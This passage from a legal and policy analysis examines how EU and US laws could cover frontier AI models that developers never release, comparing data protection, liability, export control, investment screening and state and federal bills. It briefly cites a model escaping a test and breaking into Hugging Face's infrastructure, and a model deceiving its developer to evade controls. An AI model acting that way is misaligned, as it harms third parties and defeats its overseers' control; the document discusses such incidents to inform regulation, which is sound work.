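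A foreign developer that offers nothing in Europe therefore probably does not come under the GDPR just by scraping. That would change if it used its model to compile profiles of European politicians, or followed particular people's accounts over time to predict what they would do. Baker McKenzie expects the authorities to take a broader view of the GDPR's reach when a foreign scraper targets websites in the EU, especially if the company has a European affiliate, but notes that the 2026 guidelines do not address the point directly. Renting servers in Finland would not by itself bring the developer under the GDPR. The Finnish cloud company would have its own duties, such as keeping the data secure, but the EDPB says that these do not extend the GDPR to a foreign client whose processing is otherwise outside it.

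Even if the authorities won the legal argument, they would struggle to enforce their orders. The Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) found that by April 2025 Clearview faced roughly €100 million in European penalties and had paid nothing. CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* reports that the company had not contested most of the decisions.

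Campaigners and regulators have therefore turned to the company's managers. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria that could expose executives to prison, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* reports that the Dutch authority has said it will investigate whether it can fine the managers personally. An executive who wants to travel to Europe may take a personal charge more seriously than a fine that nobody can collect, but the charge still requires a breach of the GDPR.

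### Whistleblowers

Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The protection covers employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders who learn of a breach through their work. An employer may not dismiss or demote them for reporting the breach, and an employer that does either after a report must prove that it had another reason. A confidentiality agreement does not remove the protection.

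According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a general complaint tool in addition to its whistleblower tool, so people can easily send it information about an unreleased model. Their protection is less certain, because the whistleblower directive covers reports about breaches, and a developer that is not a provider cannot breach the provider duties.

A whistleblower can be protected even if she is mistaken about the law, but she needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach within the directive's scope. Suppose one of the Dublin engineers reports that the company is running its unreleased model with poor security. She could point out that the Commission has said that internal use might count as placing a model on the market. A court could well find her belief reasonable even if it later decided that the company had no duties for the model.

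Irish law gives her a better argument because it also protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, wherever the danger arises. She may therefore not need to show a breach of the AI Act. For that kind of concern, she would probably be safer going to an Irish authority than to the AI Office, since the directive's protection for reports to EU bodies depends on a breach of EU law. The directive generally requires companies to set up an internal reporting channel once they have 50 workers, so an Irish subsidiary with 40 might not have one.

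An engineer in California can also report through the Office's tool, but if her employer dismissed her, an American court would apply American law. Her report might still be valuable, since she may know about a pilot customer in Munich that has not been made public. If there is no such customer, the Office would learn about a danger it has no power to address.

### Exports

The EU's export controls, set out in Regulation (EU) 2021/821, require a licence to export listed dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Exporting includes sending software or technology abroad electronically, even without a sale, so the Dublin office can export an item by sending it to its own headquarters. National authorities grant or refuse the licences.

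As updated in 2025, the list covers some advanced chips but not the weights of general-purpose models. It also covers software specially designed to control or deliver intrusion tools. A general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking does not fit that description well, but an agent the company built specifically to break into computers might.

Authorities can also require a licence for an unlisted item, for example if it may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. A country may add its own restrictions to protect public security or human rights. These powers could stop the Dublin office from sending a dangerous model to a particular buyer or country. They would rarely affect transfers to California, because a standing EU authorisation covers most listed exports to the United States.

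The company in California exports nothing from the Union, so European export controls do not apply to it. If it trained its model in Finland and downloaded the weights to California, it would be exporting them. A data centre in the Union could therefore matter under export control, even though it makes no difference under the AI Act's chapter on models. The company would need a licence only if the model were listed or an authority had intervened. Export controls can limit who receives a model, but they do not require anyone to test it or contain it during training.

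### Investors and mergers

Investment screening begins when a foreign investor buys into a company in the Union. The EU revised its rules in Regulation (EU) 2026/1386, which will apply from 17 January 2028, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026). All member states will have to require approval before foreign investors take over companies in certain sensitive fields. According to Noerr's *European Parliament votes on new FDI Screening Regulation*, these include companies that research or develop AI systems "meeting specified criteria". A European Parliament summary describes the category more broadly, as companies that research or develop AI technologies.

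Neither description depends on a product, so the rules can apply to a laboratory that only does research. A foreign fund that wanted to buy a Paris developer such as AMI Labs would probably need French approval if the company's work met the criteria. The authority could refuse or impose conditions, and investors who ignore them face penalties. A condition might require the company to keep its weights in France or to limit the investor's access to them, which would reduce the risk of theft or misuse. But the authority's task is to protect security and public order from foreign investors, so it has no general power to supervise how a laboratory trains its models.

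Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026) reports that investors cannot avoid the rules by buying through a subsidiary in the EU, though each country still makes the final decision. Authorities will also be able to examine deals that nobody notified. Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland* (2026) says they may do so for at least 15 months after completion, and in some countries for up to five years.

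Americans already own the company with the Dublin office, so the rules matter only if ownership changes. If a fund from another non-EU country took control of the American parent, it would also control the Irish subsidiary, and Ireland might want to review that part of the deal. Ireland could not review an investment in a company that exists only in California. No European authority could review Nvidia's investment in SSI on the same basis, because SSI's offices are in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

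Merger control can reach further because it does not require the target to have a European office, but the ordinary EU thresholds are based on turnover. Under the main test, at least two of the companies must each have a turnover of more than €250 million a year in the Union. Meta's attempted purchase of SSI in 2025 would not have met this test.

National authorities can sometimes refer smaller deals to the Commission. In 2024, several asked it to examine an arrangement in which Microsoft hired most of the AI developer Inflection's staff and licensed its models. The Commission considered the arrangement a merger, but the countries withdrew their requests after the Court of Justice ruled in *Illumina* (2024) that countries cannot refer deals they have no power to review themselves. Later that year, Italy used a power under its national law to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a small Israeli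 company whose software manages AI chips. Nvidia contested the referral in court, and the Commission approved the deal without conditions.

A purchase of the company in California could therefore come before the Commission if a member state had a suitable power and could show an effect on competition within its territory. The Commission could then block the deal or demand concessions. Its aim would be to protect competition, which may conflict with safety because a common remedy is to give rivals access to an important technology. For a dangerous model, that would mean more copies or more users.

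### Damage in Europe

Liability law applies once something has gone wrong. If an unreleased model escapes from a test and damages computers in Munich, much as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure, the victim can bring an ordinary negligence claim even though the developer had supplied the model to nobody. A court would normally apply German law because the damage occurred in Germany, under the *Rome II* Regulation, which contains the EU's rules on which country's law applies. The victim would have to show, among other things, that the developer had been careless, for example by connecting a test environment to the internet.

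That could be hard to prove without access to the developer's records. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to make such proof easier for people harmed by AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025, so victims must rely mainly on national law.

The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, even if they were not negligent. It covers software, including AI systems, that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and a product is put into service when it is first used in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. The directive would therefore seem to cover an in-house assistant that engineers in Dublin start using in January 2027. If the assistant were defective and destroyed a family's photographs, the family could claim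 compensation from the company.

The directive protects only individuals, so a company whose servers the model damaged would have to rely on negligence. Even for individuals, it excludes property and data used purely for professional purposes. The company in California would also have a defence that the one with the Dublin office lacks, because nobody has used its system in the Union. A claimant might answer that an escaped agent running on a German server is in use there, but a court would have to stretch the definition to cover a use that nobody intended.

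Criminal law is less useful. Under a 2013 directive, member states must punish people who intentionally break into computer systems, and a state has jurisdiction if the system is on its territory, even if the culprit is abroad. But when a model breaks into a system against its developer's wishes, there may be no person who intended it. The case would be much stronger if engineers had noticed the intrusion and let it continue.

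A court can order a developer to pay compensation but does not usually supervise how it tests its next model. The prospect of paying damages still gives the developer a reason to be careful, and damages, unlike the AI Act's fines, have no fixed ceiling. In the worst cases, though, the harm might exceed what the company could pay.

A victim also has a better chance than the Commission of collecting from the company in California. California's statute on foreign money judgments covers compensation but excludes fines. The company could object that the German court had no authority over a business whose only connection to Germany was an accident, and a Californian court might agree. The victim could avoid that objection by suing in California from the start.

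### Publicly funded computing

European governments can set conditions on the use of computers they pay for. EuroHPC, a partnership of the EU, European states and private members, awards time on public supercomputers, mostly to organisations established in Europe. The conditions take effect by contract after a developer applies for computing time, so they can apply from the first day of training.

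These machines are large enough to matter. Jupiter, at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. At 10^15 operations a second each and 40% utilisation, the whole machine could reach the systemic-risk threshold in

10^25 ÷ (24,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.04 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 12 days. A project with 5% of the machine would need eight months.

Access terms now deal mainly with who may apply, what they may use the machine for and how they report their results. The AI Act does not prevent a funder from also requiring tests for dangerous capabilities, secure storage of the weights and reports of accidents. The operator could stop a project that broke these terms, which the AI Office cannot do to a developer outside the Act. Such conditions could address the safety of the model more directly than any other measure here.

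But these conditions bind only developers that want public computing time. A company with billions of dollars can rent chips elsewhere, and the company in California would be unlikely to qualify even if it applied. The conditions would matter most for universities and young European companies, which might otherwise train powerful models under the AI Act's research exemptions.

### Which laws have the most practical force

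The table ranks the laws by what an authority or claimant could realistically achieve against each company, with 1 as the strongest. It assumes that neither company uses public computing and that both train on data from the web.

| Law | Company with a Dublin office | Company only in California | Bearing on the model's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | 1: inspections, fines, and orders to stop processing or erase the model | 2: probably does not apply to scraping alone; fines hard to collect | Indirect, through security and erasure |
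| Liability for damage | 2: negligence and, for individuals, product liability | 1: mainly negligence; compensation may be collectable | Encourages care, but applies only after harm |
| Whistleblower protection | 3: protects staff in Ireland, possibly without a breach of the Act | 3: reports may help the AI Office, but EU law does little for the employee | Can reveal dangers, but cannot remove them |
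| Investment screening | 4: relevant if a foreign investor takes control | None | Conditions on access to technology |
| Export control | 5: few transfers to the United States need an individual licence | None | Restricts who receives the model |
| Merger control | 6: relevant only to a purchase or merger | 4: the same, if a member state can refer the deal | None; remedies may spread the model |
| Conditions on public computing | None unless it applies for time | None | Potentially direct |

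Data protection comes first for the company with the Dublin office because the authority does not have to wait for an accident or a change of ownership. It can ask during training how the company obtained its data. Liability comes first for the company in California largely because the alternatives are weak. Before an accident, no law in the table lets a European authority make either company test its model for dangerous capabilities.

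Hiring one engineer in Lisbon to prepare its training data could bring the Californian company's legal position much closer to the one in the other column. If the job were stable enough to count as an establishment, the GDPR would apply to that data under Article 3(1), and the company could no longer argue that it was only scraping from abroad.

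## How a law could cover models that are never released

The EU AI Act ties its duties for general-purpose models to their first supply on the Union market. A law can instead apply when a company trains a model or uses it internally. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers both. According to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), a frontier developer is anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The definition applies even if no one else ever gets the model. It also counts the compute a developer intends to use, so a company can come under the law on the first day of a training run.

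### California's SB 53

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer can therefore hire an outside safety tester without deploying its model. The AI Act leaves this point to interpretation. SB 53 mentions internal use separately wherever the legislature wanted to cover it.

Most of these provisions apply to "large" frontier developers. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of internal use, including a model getting around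 human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks.

These duties are fairly light. Each company sets its own risk thresholds, nobody has to approve a model before staff use it, and the law does not define "extensively". Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Still, a Californian official can learn from these summaries about a model that the AI Office might not know exists.

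SB 53 applies only above 10^26 training operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example performs 8 × 10^18 operations a second, so it would need

10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 145 days. The 90-day run on that cluster would produce a model that the AI Act presumes to carry systemic risk, but not a frontier model in California.

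A developer is "large" only if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. SSI has no revenue, so it would not qualify even if it trained the world's most powerful model in Palo Alto. If it trained a model above the compute threshold, it would still have to be truthful about catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It would not have to publish a framework or submit summaries about internal use.

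The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably count only if the model had deceived its own developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California may change the revenue test. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, including that of a large developer, "so that it applies to well-resourced frontier developers". A company with billions of dollars is well-resourced even if it has no sales. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to make.

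### New York and the federal bills

New York's RAISE Act originally had a test that covered such companies better. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the version first signed into law defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing power to train such models. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, so one run could have been enough to meet the test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment replaced this test with California's revenue threshold. The change made the two states' laws more consistent but exempted companies without revenue from the main duties.

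New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to send the regulator summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Law firms describe the law's territorial reach differently. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes it as covering models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, which would include a model that a company runs there only for its own use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says it applies to developers that make their models available in the state. Even under that narrower reading, a company that sells one model in New York might have to report on others it keeps in-house.

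The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version from Rep. Trahan's office. This power would apply regardless of the developer's revenue. Disobeying an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, so two days of violations could cost SSI more than the AI Act's maximum fine of €15 million.

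The routine duties in that version do depend on size. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer must have had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the preceding 36 months. A company without revenue therefore again avoids the duties to publish a framework and report on internal use.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two stronger proposals. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, to be the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models "before internal or external deployment". It would also let the government require human oversight of AI research and limit how fast capabilities grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December 2026,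 would require approval before release. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, that requirement would not stop a company from using an unapproved model in-house.

A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would let federal evaluators ask developers for internal figures on how much AI development their models do, including work that no human reviews, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. None of these bills has become law. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked the Senate for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

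### What the EU can do without new legislation

The European Commission could revise its guidelines within months, without a vote in Parliament. It has committed to updating them as necessary, particularly in response to technological, societal and market developments. It could explain when an internal process is "essential" to a product, whether the exception for internal use applies to systemic-risk models, and what happens when a model escapes from a test. So far it has promised only to assess each incident separately.

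Clearer guidelines would help companies that want to comply, and the others would learn which arguments to expect. But guidelines could not impose a duty that is not in the Act. If the Commission declared that every systemic-risk model in Europe is on the market from its first internal use, a developer could ignore the declaration, wait for an enforcement decision and challenge that decision in court.

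The Commission can also change some of the Act's technical rules through delegated acts, which are binding. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that it may amend the compute threshold for systemic risk and supplement the benchmarks and indicators to keep up with the state of the art. It might seem that lowering the threshold would bring more unreleased models under the Act, but the threshold only sorts models whose developers are already providers. If M is the set of models on the Union market, C(m) is the training compute of model m, and T is the threshold, the models presumed to owe the heavier duties are

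{m in M : C(m) > T}.

Whatever value the Commission chooses for T, this set contains only members of M. A threshold of 10^24 would add smaller models that are on sale, but even a threshold of zero would leave out a model that nobody has supplied. The Commission also could not use a delegated act to redefine M. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows such acts to change only the non-essential elements of a law, and who must obey the law is clearly an essential element.

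The EU could also wait for the Court of Justice to decide whether the Act already covers unreleased models. If the Commission fined a provider over an in-house model, the provider could challenge the decision in the General Court, and the losing side could appeal to the Court of Justice. A national court could refer the question sooner, for example if an engineer in Dublin sued her employer because she lost her job after reporting an unreleased model, and the case depended on whether the employer had breached the Act.

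Either route could take years. The Court might accept the argument from recital 97, but that would mainly help with models that people use in the Union. If the Court rejected the argument, the Commission would also lose the benefit of any caution that companies' lawyers now show because the law is uncertain.

### Changing the trigger

To cover unreleased models reliably, the EU would have to amend the Act itself, which requires a Commission proposal and the agreement of Parliament and the member states. The MEP Sergey Lagodinsky has already raised the possibility of such an update.

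The simplest amendment would extend "putting into service" to general-purpose models and add the phrase to the rules on models in Articles 1, 2 and 3(3). A company that used its own model in the Union would then be the model's provider, and so would fall under the AI Office's powers over providers. The legislature would also have to adjust the research exclusions in Articles 2(8) and 3(63) so that a company could not describe years of daily use as development.

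Other triggers would reach different developers:

| What would start the duties | In-house models of OpenAI or Anthropic | A Paris laboratory that releases nothing | SSI, with no work in the Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply on the Union market, as now | Disputed | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Use in the Union, including the developer's own | Covered if staff there use them | Covered | Not covered |
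| Training in the Union | Covered only if training happens there | Covered if it trains there | Not covered |
| Having another model on the Union market | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Foreseeable serious effects in the Union | Covered in principle | Covered | Covered in principle, but hard to prove |

Only the last trigger covers SSI. It has a precedent in competition law. In *Intel* (2017), the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission may act against conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the Union. A model on a server in California may have no effect in Europe unless it escapes or someone steals it, so its developer would have a good argument that any effect was neither immediate nor foreseeable.

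Combining two criteria, a developer's own use of its model in the Union and its having another model on the market there, would cover most of the developers that the AI Office can realistically supervise. The EU should not copy California's revenue test. It could also change the fine, since 3% of turnover is zero for a developer with no revenue. The July version of the FRONTIER Act already defines spending on AI development, and a ceiling based on that figure would have more effect on a laboratory without customers.

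### Whether the EU should extend the Act

The first argument for extending the law to unreleased models is that a company's best model may be one of them. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. If the staff debates at Anthropic and OpenAI end in favour of internal use, future models could stay internal permanently. Pistillo also cites researchers who fear that using models to build their successors could make capabilities grow so fast that people could no longer understand or control the result. A law that applies only once a model is sold might not take effect until after several generations of such work.

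A model can also harm people in a country where it was never sold, as the Hugging Face incident showed. If a model escapes, the harm to its victims is the same whether or not its developer had European customers.

Opponents can reply that the Act's legal basis does not support this extension. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the same treaty, which lets the EU harmonise national rules to improve the internal market. In *Tobacco Advertising* (2000), the Court of Justice annulled a directive because that article does not give the EU a general power to regulate the market. A model that nobody sells has little to do with trade between member states. However, the Act already covers AI systems that companies make for their own use, and different rules for AI laboratories in France and Ireland could affect where companies set up. The extension would probably survive a challenge as applied to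 developers operating in the Union. The link to the internal market is much weaker for a laboratory that works only in California.

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research, and a duty that starts before release would affect researchers more than the present rules do. But the EU already regulates dangerous research that leads to no product. Under a 2009 directive on genetically modified micro-organisms, laboratories must assess the risks, contain the organisms and, in many cases, notify the authorities before starting work. AI developers would have duties close to these if the law followed the Commission official's comparison with an escaped virus. Opponents could object that the directive rests on the EU's environmental powers and not on Article 114.

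A high compute threshold would exempt nearly all academic work. A more practical objection is that companies might spend less time using a model internally before release if doing so triggered every duty in Article 55, and this is when staff often find its faults. A rule modelled on SB 53, applying only to extensive internal use, would reduce that risk, though the EU would need to define "extensive". Pistillo reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already have thresholds for automated AI research in their safety policies, so the burden on large companies should also be modest.

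A better objection is that the law would be hard to enforce. The Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe. A trigger based on use in the Union would also give a company with a Dublin office a reason to close it and move the work to California, where the model would be no safer. These problems are a strong reason not to design the amendment around SSI, but only a weak reason not to cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which have customers in Europe.

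An extension could also cause conflict with the United States, which might object if European officials demanded access to a model that an American company uses only at home. The US government has already cut off ENISA's access to Mythos with an export order. The EU could reduce this conflict by accepting documents that companies prepare for American regulators. For example, a company could send the AI Office the same summary of internal-use risks that it sends to California. SB 53 and the RAISE Act similarly let developers comply with incident-reporting requirements by meeting equivalent federal rules.

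This would not help with SSI, which does not have to give California such a summary while it has no revenue. For a laboratory in Palo Alto, an American law like the SAFE AI Act would protect Europeans better than an amendment to the AI Act, because American evaluators could test the model before the laboratory's staff began using it.
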